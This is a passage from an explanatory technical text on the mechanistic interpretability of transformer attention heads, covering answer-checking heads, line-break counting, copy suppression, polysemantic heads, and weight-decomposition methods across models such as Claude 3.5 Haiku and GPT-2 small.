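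The OV circuits differ too. When a concordance head attends to "banana", it writes "plausible property" features at the colour word, while a discordance head writes "discordant statement" features.

This pattern extends beyond bananas. Interactions between features through W_QK are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads, and so are the eigenvalues of W_QK. If v is an eigenvector with a real eigenvalue λ, and both positions contain v, then v adds

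v^T W_QK v / sqrt(d_head) = λ ‖v‖² / sqrt(d_head)

to the score. With a positive λ, shared content attracts attention, and with a negative λ it repels it. A researcher can check this from the weights alone, without a dictionary of features.

To test the circuit, Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one on the yellow prompt, changing only the query side of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads more, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". In further experiments, they flipped the answer by scaling the output of just one head of either kind, and scaling several strengthened the effect.

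Flipping "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger changes than flipping "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. This may be because several concordance heads check different aspects of a statement and every check must pass, while a single mismatch is enough to reject it. A person can reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 because the number is far too large, or because it is odd, without working out the product. This explanation is a guess, since nobody has shown which aspects the individual heads check.

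### Checking without computing

The same heads help the model answer "18+5=23?". At "23", a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5 is active on the query side. Paired with "5" on the key side, it raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers those of the discordance heads. If the question has 6 instead of 5, these effects reverse. Again, Kamath and colleagues saw no clear evidence that the model first computes the sum and then compares it with 23. They concluded that the model has separate mechanisms for checking answers and computing them.

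The steering test is good evidence that these heads influence the answer to the banana question, but it doesn't rule out that the model also computes the answer elsewhere. The absence of such a step from an attribution graph is weaker evidence against this, because the graphs leave some of the computation in unlabelled error terms. For the sum, the evidence is attention patterns and attributions. "Without computing" must also be read narrowly, since recognising that 18 and 23 are 5 apart is itself a kind of arithmetic. Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary and don't know how many kinds of property the heads can check.

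Smaller models provide independent evidence for the separation. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models had to judge short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." In the lower and middle layers, the paper found "consistency heads", which attend strongly between the digits of the two results when those digits match. Other heads attend strongly when the digits differ.

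These heads compare only the numbers written in the solution, so they miss an error that appears in both results. When both results were wrongly given as 16, Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged the solution correctly only about 12 per cent of the time, although it could complete the sum itself without error. Patching six consistency heads with activations from a solution that was wrong in one place was enough to change the model's verdict. Bertolazzi and colleagues could read the correct sum from the residual stream only in higher layers, after the heads had made the comparison. When they added the activations from layer 22 at layer 1, accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

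This supports the idea that checking and computing can be separate. The two kinds of check differ, though, because the consistency heads match digits while the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku test a relation among three numbers.

### The item that doesn't belong

Luger and colleagues examined another middle-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends mainly to places, people and teams. It attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. This suggested that the head attends to things that don't belong together. In test sentences, it attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" rather than to "Modrić", who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to the only non-European country in a list.

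For a larger test, they generated 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in a certain country when one is foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

They then compared the head's query vectors for countries with its key vectors for cities, after subtracting the average of each group. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In the residual stream, the average similarity between a country and its own cities is +0.17. After multiplication by W_Q and W_K, it is −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities in other countries. The foreign city therefore stands out because the head lowers the scores of the other cities. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

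For example, suppose each of the four home cities scores −2 and the foreign city scores 0. The foreign city then receives 65 per cent of the attention that the five share, and each home city receives about 9 per cent.

The head is harder to understand on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attends from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The passage also mentions Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. An earlier head attends from that "a" to "chikumbuso" and writes "Zambian" features there, at the "a". The later head's keys read these features, which is K-composition. The largest contribution to its attention score comes from pairing a "Zambian" feature in the key with an "Ivory Coast" feature in the query.

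When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it fell to 0.10. The median weight for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. A match therefore suppresses attention, as the hypothesis predicts, but a mismatch alone doesn't explain a weight as high as 0.87.

Luger and colleagues say they only partly understand this head. Some of the texts it responds to don't involve places, and others link places in the same region with no odd one out. They also concentrated on where the head attends, so it isn't clear what later layers do with its output.

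### Deciding when to break a line

Some comparisons depend on a difference between two quantities. Many emails, scanned articles and source code files have a maximum line width, so a model of such text has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model receives only tokens, without character counts, but it has to compare the number of characters in the current line with the width of earlier lines, then compare the space left with the length of the next word.

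In the main example, the line limit is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42, ending with "also called". The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model predicts a line break.

#### Lengths as points on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 residual stream over many texts for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95 per cent of their variance. Ten features cover overlapping stretches of this curve. At "called", for instance, two features are active, one for counts of about 35 to 55 and another for 45 to 65. Line-break tokens carry similar information about the width of the line that just ended.

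The character count comes mostly from attention heads in the first two layers. Each head first attends to the last line break, then spreads its attention over recent tokens once the line is long enough. Its attention pattern therefore gives a rough count of the tokens in the line. The OV circuit converts this to characters, at about four per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. One first-layer head switches after about four tokens. Before that, it writes a count of 5 to 20 characters, and once it no longer attends to the line break, it writes about 40, with a correction. Other heads switch at different points, so combining them gives a better estimate. The five main heads in the first layer account for 93 per cent of the variance in the true count, and 11 heads across both layers account for 97 per cent.

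A curve is more useful for attention than a straight line. If the model stored a count i and a width k as lengths along one direction, the attention score would be proportional to i × k. For any given width, the score would keep rising with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line of text.

A circle solves this problem. Suppose the model stores the count as (cos ωi, sin ωi) and the width as (cos ωk, sin ωk), where ω is the angle per character. If W_QK turns the width vector back by ε characters, then, apart from a constant factor,

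score = cos(ω(k − ε − i))

This score is highest when i = k − ε, which is ε characters before the limit, whatever the line width. If ω is 2 degrees and ε is 5, a line with a limit of 50 characters scores 1 at 45 characters and 0.64 at 20. With a limit of 80, the highest score is at 75 characters.

A single circle gives a broad peak, but extra dimensions allow a sharper one. The model's curve is close to a combination of circles that turn at different speeds. Gurnee and colleagues found that such a combination explains at most 10 per cent less of the variance than the best possible choice of the same number of directions.

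#### The boundary heads

To see whether any heads use this method, Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe (a linear classifier that reads a quantity from a model's activations) for each character count and each line width, then compared the two sets. They report that in the residual stream the probes are most alike when the count equals the width, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. In the query and key space of what they call a boundary head, the similarity reaches almost 1, at counts slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

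The boundary head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Its output activates features that detect the approaching limit. Because the QK circuit compares the two lengths, the same weights work for many line widths.

One head isn't enough to tell how much space is left. Its attention rises and then falls as the line fills up, so it produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The model uses three boundary heads in the same layer, each with a different offset:

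| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

Each head's average output moves back and forth almost along a straight line, as it would if changes in attention mainly rescaled a fixed vector. The sum of the three outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, with values spaced evenly enough for later layers to distinguish them. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted that other heads would be needed to produce this curve.

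#### Will the next word fit?

Later layers combine the space left on the line with the length of the predicted word. About 90 per cent of the way through the model, these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average activations. On real text, it ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't about 91 per cent of the time.

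On the "aluminum" prompt, the most influential feature combines a "say aluminum" feature with one for the approaching line-length limit. It makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. The researchers don't know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words of more than one token.

#### Changing the count

Ablating the directions that hold the character count greatly increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens. In a more precise test on the "aluminum" prompt, the researchers replaced the average activation for the true count, μ_42, with the average for another count, μ_c:

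new activation = old activation − μ_42 + μ_c

They did this at the last two tokens in three early layers, adjusting the count at the earlier token to match. Changing only the six directions of the curve altered whether the model broke the line. The same two kinds of test also affected line breaks as expected when applied to the two directions for characters remaining. These experiments show that the model uses both quantities, but they don't isolate the boundary heads' QK circuits the way Kamath and colleagues isolated those of the concordance heads.

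The researchers also misled the model by changing only the text. Some heads that measure lines from one line break to the next also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the length of the line, drew some of these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely token. The few that greatly disrupted the prediction mostly resembled code or delimiters. The more an insertion shifted the heads' attention away from the previous line break, the more it tended to lower the probability of a new one.

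#### Do other models do the same?

Similar curves exist in many open models, though not always in the same layers. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports that probes for the character count worked best between layers 3 and 18 in the seven models tested, later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Model size wasn't the main factor in how well they predicted line breaks. Pythia-410M predicted 63.8 per cent correctly, compared with 19.7 per cent for the much larger GPT-2 XL, perhaps because their training data contained different amounts of text with fixed-width lines.

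*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small model through training. The curve formed at about the time the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Ablating the count directions had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve took shape.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a count curve shaped like a helix in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating its three main directions made line breaks much less accurate, while ablating three random directions had little or no effect. They then fine-tuned the model to make the curve closer to an ideal helix, without training it on the correct line breaks. The model's average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 4.6. But copying just the improved helix coordinates into the original model only reduced the error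 to 12.9, so the training must also have improved something else.

These three studies examine the count rather than the heads that compare it with the line width. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for heads that transform such curves in tasks including indentation and nested brackets. For indentation, the effect was 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3-4B than in two Gemma models, so models with similar curves don't necessarily use them in the same way.

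## Heads that do several unrelated things

Researchers usually name a head after its role in the task they are studying. That name can be too narrow if the task shows only one case of a more general behaviour, or incomplete if the head does quite different things in other texts. A head with several unrelated behaviours is called polysemantic. Most heads in GPT-2 small seem to be polysemantic, but one of its best-understood heads appears to have a single main role.

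### Copy suppression

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is one of the two negative name-movers, which lower the logit of the right answer in the indirect object task. It seems odd that training would produce a head that works against the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found an explanation by studying the head on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. On "All's fair in love and", the head works as follows:

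1. Earlier parts of the model predict "love" as the next token, because it has already appeared.
2. At "and", the head's query reflects this prediction. It matches the key at "love", so the head attends there.
3. The OV circuit lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

In the indirect object task, the name-mover heads predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. The prediction is correct, but the head lowers the logit as it would for a mistaken one. On repeated random tokens, the head likewise lowers the logit of the continuation that induction heads predict.

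McDougall and colleagues checked both circuits from the weights, using tables of tokens like those for the one-layer model. They represented each attended token by its output from the first MLP layer, which often matters more to later layers of GPT-2 small than the embedding. In the OV table, for 84.7 per cent of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most when the head attended to it. Many of the exceptions were function words, such as "of" and "the".

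The QK table used each token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a prediction of that token, and the first MLP layer's output for each token as the key. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, the query scored highest with the key for the same token. The match was much weaker when the queries also came from the first MLP layer's output. The head therefore compares earlier tokens with the model's current prediction, whereas a duplicate-token head compares them with the current token.

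### How much of the head does this explain?

To find out, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head writes to the logits except what copy suppression predicts. At each position, they ranked the earlier tokens by how strongly the model was already predicting them, and kept the head's output only from the top 5 per cent. From each of these outputs, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the attended token. The share explained is

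effect explained = 1 − D_partial / D_full

where D_partial is the average KL divergence from the intact model after this partial ablation, and D_full is the divergence after replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its average.

The result was 76.9 per cent with both restrictions, 95.2 per cent when only the choice of attended tokens was restricted, and 81.1 per cent when only what the head writes was restricted. Most of the unexplained effect is therefore in what the head writes. Part of the reason may be that the head also suppresses related words. For example, after attending to "prisons", it can suppress "prison" even more than "prisons".

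The 76.9 per cent figure depends on the measure, though. Copy suppression explains 82 per cent of the head's average effect on prediction error, but only 45 per cent when increases and decreases can't cancel out. Head 10.7 scored highest, but this type of ablation also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so the test is less specific than that figure makes it seem.

It also keeps the head's real attention weights for the tokens it doesn't remove. Recalculating attention using only the unembedding direction of each earlier token recovered just 25 per cent of the effect. Adding related words and fitting a scale and an offset for every token raised this to 61 per cent. Copy suppression describes the head's main behaviour well, but it doesn't fully predict how strongly the head attends.

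This behaviour also explains some of the self-repair in the indirect object circuit. Ablating the name-movers makes the model predict "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and suppress it less. The two negative heads account for 39 per cent of the compensation by later heads. Backup heads instead compensate by attending more to the names when the name-movers stop copying them. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only reason models develop this form of self-repair.

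### Most heads seem to have more than one role

Kissane and colleagues used their sparse autoencoders to survey all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Because each autoencoder covers a whole attention layer, a feature's direction d_i has one segment d_i,h for each head h. They measured a head's share of a feature by the length of its segment:

share of head h = ‖d_i,h‖ / Σ_j ‖d_i,j‖

They inspected the ten features with the largest shares in each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimated that about 90 per cent of the heads do at least two different things.

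The researchers confirmed one case without the autoencoders. Head 10.2 helps copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also helps predict the characters that follow "pic.twitter.com/". On both tasks, ablating it raised the prediction error more than ablating any other head in its layer. The overall estimate is less certain because it relies on people judging whether ten features are related, and they may not recognise a pattern that the features share.

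Sometimes a head's behaviours are different but somewhat related. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that mainly promotes the next item in an ordered series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". It also helps complete acronyms and sometimes promotes a later item in the series when the next one would be wrong.

Two heads with the same label can also differ. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.1 mostly needs a match of at least two tokens, while 5.5 needs only one. In natural examples of longer matches, they replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens, leaving a match of one. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction predicts fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. In the indirect object task, different words usually precede the subject's two mentions, so only one token matches. This may be why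 the circuit Wang and colleagues found includes 5.5 but not 5.1.

### Three behaviours in a line-width head

One of the heads that help Claude 3.5 Haiku measure line width turns out to have two other jobs. Luger and colleagues looked at the texts on which it was most active and found three patterns:

| Behaviour | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Years | "776" in "1776" | "1" |
| Split words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |
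| Line breaks | a line break | an earlier line break |

The first two arise because the tokenizer splits long words and the years from 1000 to 1999 into parts.

Three patterns in the text could still be a single behaviour if the head represents the tokens in similar ways. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where its output was largest. They then plotted each set along its directions of greatest variance. In all three plots, the behaviours formed separate clusters.

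Such plots can mislead, because the directions in which vectors vary most may not be the ones that affect attention. But the clusters match the patterns in the text, and the three behaviours cover most of the examples the researchers saw. A stronger test, which nobody has done yet, would be to build three separate heads, one for each behaviour, and show that together they reproduce the original head.

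Even the behaviour for years is only partly understood. QK attribution shows that the score comes from pairing a feature for the three-digit ending with a feature for "1", which should work for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. They don't explain this limit, which neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed.

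### One behaviour or many?

The answer-selection head in the same model is harder to classify. On multiple-choice questions, it attends to the option that carries a "correct answer" feature and copies the letter stored there. On ordinary text, its OV circuit also copies whatever the attended position holds, but its QK circuit responds to many kinds of content. In one example the head helps with a function that classifies sentiment, and in another with a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the key contains a feature that marks some content as relevant, and the query contains a feature indicating that the model is about to produce that content.

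These cases follow the same template but use different features. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice questions is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. One could therefore say that the head has a single behaviour, "copy the relevant content", or many behaviours that share an OV circuit. The same kind of plot that separated the three behaviours of the line-width head shows only a continuous cloud for this head.

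Luger and colleagues looked for further evidence in the weights by multiplying the "correct answer" feature by W_K and searching for other features that gave similar keys. The closest ones marked other kinds of relevant content, even though their directions in the residual stream were nearly perpendicular to that of "correct answer". This suggests that the head treats these features as one kind of thing. They found the same pattern on the query side. When they ran a similar analysis on the line-width head's behaviour for years, the most strongly connected features were all about years.

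The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single role, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and they lack a description precise enough to test on the rest. "Attends to relevant content" is so broad that it could fit almost any head that copies something useful. The description of copy suppression, by contrast, specifies which tokens the head should attend to and which logits should fall, so a researcher can count the cases where the head doesn't behave as described.

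### Polysemanticity without superposition

Individual neurons can also respond to unrelated things, and superposition is the usual explanation. A head has another way to combine unrelated behaviours, because it can write in many directions while a neuron can write in only one.

Suppose a neuron responds to both years and line breaks. In both cases, it adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. A later layer can't distinguish the two from this vector alone, so it needs information from other neurons. Luger and colleagues' definition of superposition includes this case.

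Suppose a head writes (1, 0) when it attends from one part of a year to another, and (0, 1) when it attends from one line break to another. A later layer can read the first coordinate to detect years and the second to detect line breaks, without using any other head. W_QK can also contain one term that pairs the parts of a year and another that pairs line breaks. A head with d_head = 64 can have up to 64 independent directions in each circuit, so it can be polysemantic without superposition. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether this is true of the line-width head.

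The contrast with neurons depends on how one defines superposition. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reserves the term for networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. Under this definition, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition too. For example, a network can multiply two numbers x and y by using

xy = (x + y)² / 4 − (x − y)² / 4

Neurons that help compute these squares respond to both x and y, although the network represents only two quantities. A later layer still has to combine several neurons to get the answer, so the difference Luger and colleagues describe between a neuron's output and a head's output holds under either definition.

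The difference affects how attention should be decomposed. Luger and colleagues expect a good decomposition to split the line-width head into three units, but think it might leave the answer-selection head as a single unit with many directions. Several current methods learn units that each write in only one direction, so they would divide even a single copying behaviour among many units.

### Describing heads with rules

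A description of a head is easier to test if a computer can apply it to any text. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extracted such descriptions automatically from GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each of the 144 heads, then sampled 100 output features per head and looked for rules that predict when each is active. They considered three kinds:

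- **Skip-gram rules**: a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- **Absence rules**: "Montreal" followed later by "speaks" suppresses "English".
- **Counting rules**: the output depends on how often something occurs.

Skip-gram rules are like the skip-trigrams of the one-layer model, but with features in place of tokens. For each output feature, with direction u, the researchers looked for pairs of a query feature d_q and a key feature d_k that had both a high attention score, d_q^T W_QK d_k, and a high value score, u^T W_V d_k. They considered up to 10,000 pairs per output feature and selected the most important.

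About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most of the features well, though features in later layers needed more rules and were predicted less accurately. The test was fairly easy because it used the texts where a feature was most active and random texts where it was inactive, with few near misses, in which a rule applies but the feature is inactive. Friedman and colleagues tested the rules only as predictions and didn't put them back into the model, so how that would affect the model's performance is unknown.

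An absence rule says that a feature activates only if a certain token is missing. For example, one first-layer feature is normally active at "com" when "://" appears earlier, as in a web address. But "com" has a higher attention score with "twitter" (0.097) than with "://" (0.079), and the value score of "twitter" is slightly negative, so when "twitter" is present, it draws attention away from "://" and the feature stays inactive. The researchers found evidence of absence rules for more than a quarter of the features even in the first layer. Someone who looked only at texts where a feature is active would probably miss these rules, so texts where it almost activates matter too.

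### Replacing heads with programs

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) gave a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, examples of a head's attention patterns and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the patterns from the text alone. They did this for all 1,664 heads in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, for about $150 in total. They tested the programs by putting them into the models the heads came from.

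To score a program, they compared its attention weights Â with the real weights A:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

The sums run over all pairs of positions, and a perfect match scores 1. For each head, the researchers chose the best program from the whole collection. The average overlap was 79 per cent for Llama-3B. The paper gives two sets of averages for the other two models that generate text, with GPT-2 small at 69 or 61 per cent and TinyLlama at 74 or 67 per cent. BERT, which can also attend to later tokens, was harder to predict.

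Next, they replaced the real attention patterns with those from the programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing the patterns in a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 per cent. Perplexity is e raised to the average prediction error, so a 16 per cent rise means the error grew by about 0.15 nats. They could replace 30 to 40 per cent of the original patterns without the models doing significantly worse on six sets of multiple-choice questions.

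These results are weaker than they sound, because some of the replaced heads contribute very little. In TinyLlama, setting the outputs of the same heads to zero raised perplexity no more than replacing them with programs did, for up to about a quarter of the heads. On the questions, the two methods scored nearly the same for up to about a third of the heads in TinyLlama and about half in GPT-2 small. The programs had a clearer advantage on perplexity in GPT-2 small and Llama-3B, where they did better than zeroing at every level tested.

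Many of the best-matched heads attend mainly to the first token, as heads often do when idle. A program can therefore have a high overlap with a head and still miss everything else the head does. Suppose a head attends entirely to the first token at 90 per cent of positions and entirely to other tokens at the remaining 10 per cent. A program that always attends to the first token would have an overlap of 0.9 / 1.1, or 82 per cent, without predicting any of the head's useful behaviour. Similarly, a program could match a common behaviour of a polysemantic head and miss a rare one.

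The best program for a head was written for a different head in 95.8 per cent of cases in GPT-2 small and 99.9 per cent in TinyLlama. This shows that many heads have similar attention patterns. The programs don't describe or change the OV circuits, so heads with similar patterns may still have different OV circuits. The programs also cover one head at a time, whereas *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that the units it found in attention layers usually span several heads.

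## Previous-token attention in a small model: one behaviour spread over many heads

One behaviour can be spread over several attention heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., Goodfire, 2026) splits the weight matrices of each layer into small pieces, which can span several heads. In one layer, a single pair of pieces produces attention to the previous token in most of the heads.

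The model has 67 million parameters, and the team trained it on The Pile, a large public collection of text. It has four layers of six heads each, with d_model = 768, d_head = 128 and rotary position embeddings.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

The method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W = Σ_c u_c v_c^T + Δ

Each piece reads one direction of its input, v_c, and writes one direction, u_c. Δ is a small remainder. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can also separate mechanisms in superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 pieces for the model's 24 matrices, not counting the embedding and unembedding. About 10,000 were still in use at the end of training.

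Any matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this form. The training is meant to find one in which the model needs few pieces at any given token. A second network estimates the importance of each piece at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training then removes unimportant pieces, wholly or partly, and compares the output with that of the original model. It also penalises the number of pieces marked as important, which keeps the second network from marking them all. On average, 205 pieces count as important at each token, or about 2 per cent of those in use.

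The output should stay nearly the same whichever unimportant pieces are removed. Removing them all at once would be too weak a test. If one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone shifts the logit by 3, so both matter. With only the weaker test, training could also produce a separate piece for every text, which would give the right output without explaining how the model works. The stricter test rules this out, because such pieces would interfere with each other when several were present.

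There are too many combinations to check, so the training tries some at random and uses an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the removals that do the most damage. The result is only partly robust. Removing random amounts of the unimportant pieces raises the prediction error from the original model's 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model reached after about 27 per cent of its training. An adversary with 20 steps of search can change the output by a KL divergence of 0.83, and one with 320 steps can change it by 40, so removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces still badly damages the model. Bushnaq and colleagues expect to improve on this, but they don't aim for complete robustness, since an adversary can exploit random interference from circuits that are normally inactive.

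### One pair of pieces in most of the heads

A piece of W_Q reads the same direction, v_Q, for all the heads in a layer, but writes a different vector, u_Q^h, into each head's query. Pieces of W_K do the same for keys. Each pair of a query piece and a key piece therefore adds one term to the attention score of head h:

(v_Q · x_q) (v_K · x_k) (u_Q^h)^T R_(k−q) u_K^h / sqrt(d_head)

The first two factors depend on the contents of the two positions. The rest depends only on the head and, through the rotation R_(k−q), on the distance between the positions. The terms for all the pairs add up to the head's score, apart from the small remainders.

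In layer 1, the second of the model's four layers, head 1.1 looks like an ordinary previous-token head, the kind that induction heads rely on. It puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token. Several other heads in the layer also attend to that token, though less strongly.

The largest query piece and the largest key piece in this layer are important at 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens respectively, so they contribute to the scores almost regardless of the text. Their effect varies mainly with distance. It is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones in every head except 1.4.

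Bushnaq and colleagues removed query pieces one at a time to see how the average attention changed. Removing this piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended strongly to them, while removing any other piece made no visible difference. Subtracting only this pair's term from the scores had the same effect.

The second test is useful because the query piece has another role. It also works with a key piece that responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words, such as "the" and "and", to direct attention to the previous boundary in the text. Heads 1.0 and 1.5 attend to boundaries a few tokens back, while 1.4 can attend to ones much further away.

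These tests are good evidence that attention in several heads depends on the same query piece, but they don't show that the heads work together. Because the piece is nearly always active, it acts much like a constant added to each head's query. Such a constant could serve a different function in each head, and a method that favours few pieces would still combine the separate constants into one piece. The tests also measured attention, not the effect on the model's predictions.

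### What the heads move

To check whether the five heads duplicate one another by moving the same information, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the heads' OV circuits read from and write to, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary more. The read directions overlapped about as much as in random matrices or slightly less, and the write directions about as much or slightly more.

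The researchers acknowledge that these differences are very weak. At most, the differences suggest that the heads copy different parts of the previous token's vector. Using several heads this way would make sense, because one head can read at most 128 of the residual stream's 768 independent directions, while five could read up to 640.

Previous-token attention can help the model choose a pronoun that matches an earlier noun. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. In layer 3, query and key pieces that are important at almost every token make "lost" attend to "princess". A value piece at "princess" carries the information that the word refers to a woman, and an output piece at "lost" uses it to raise the logit of "her". Removing this output piece made "his" the top prediction. Because the attention here hardly depends on the words, the OV circuit has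 to supply the information specific to "princess".

With "prince" instead, the model relied on different value and output pieces. These were less specific to gender, which suggests that the model predicts "his" by default.

A small circuit can be misleading. On the same prompt, six pieces were enough to raise the probability of "her" to 0.895, well above the full model's, but it fell below 0.0005 when an adversary chose which of the other pieces to remove. A circuit of 150 pieces, selected to withstand such removals, kept the probability at 0.443. The six pieces almost exactly match the two strongest pathways in the larger circuit, but they don't suppress pathways that lead to other answers. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem affects much of the earlier work that used masks to find circuits.

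### Detecting "it is" and "there is"

In some pairs, both pieces depend on the text. One query piece in layer 1 responds to linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remains". It usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, because a query has no effect on attention unless a key matches it. Of the two key pieces that match it, one responds to "it" and the other mainly to "there", but also to "here" and "it". So the verb attends to the earlier word in "it is unusual" and "there is a problem", but not in "she is excited".

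The detector is crude. A linking verb often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. This behaviour is much less spread out than previous-token attention, with most of it in head 1.3 and a little in 1.5.

Both key pieces tend to be important at the same tokens as four value pieces, and the key piece for "there" is also associated with a fifth. The values seem to carry both grammatical information and content, but this is inferred from which pieces occur together, without tracing how later layers use the information.

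### Other ways to replace heads

Several other methods replace heads with smaller units. They train new components to reproduce what an attention layer computes, rather than dividing up the model's weights.

| Method | QK side | OV side |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | keeps the model's attention patterns | one output direction per feature |
| Multi-token transcoder | mixes the model's attention patterns | one direction per feature |
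| Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) | learns new QK circuits, shared by groups of units | one direction per unit |
| Query-key transcoders | rebuild each head's queries and keys from features | leave this to a separate transcoder |
| Parameter decomposition | pairs of pieces from W_Q and W_K | pieces from W_V and W_O |

Attention-output autoencoders explain the least about where a model attends. Kissane and colleagues traced these autoencoders' features back through several attention layers, but only by taking the attention patterns as given. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues added such features to attribution graphs in *Progress on Attention*. This made the graphs somewhat easier to interpret, but less than expected. Many of the new features resembled ones the graphs already had.

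Jermyn and colleagues preferred multi-token transcoders, which they trained in 2025 with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Each feature is computed at the position the information comes from, and its own weighted mix of the layer's attention patterns then moves it to other positions. For example, a feature might combine 0.7 of one head's pattern with 0.3 of another's. Features for induction relied mostly on known induction heads. When the researchers limited each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and more of its features linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

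Lorsa learns where to attend as well as what to move. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 units, of which 64 are active at any token. In Llama-3.1-8B, it replaced the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000 units, of which 128 are active. The units share QK circuits in groups of 64 or 128, so the 6,000 units in a Pythia layer have only 96 different attention patterns. In 24 comparisons on Pythia-160M, automated scoring rated Lorsa units as more interpretable than autoencoder features in six and less interpretable in three, with no clear difference in the other 15.

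Some units are easy to understand. When Llama-3.1-8B completes "36+62=", three units fetch information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. But most of the units Lorsa learned were inactive, and He et al. failed in early attempts to find units that work together by Q- or K-composition.

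Researchers have since combined Lorsa with transcoders for the MLP layers of Qwen3-1.7B. The resulting graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring language model internals, list the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to each unit's attention.

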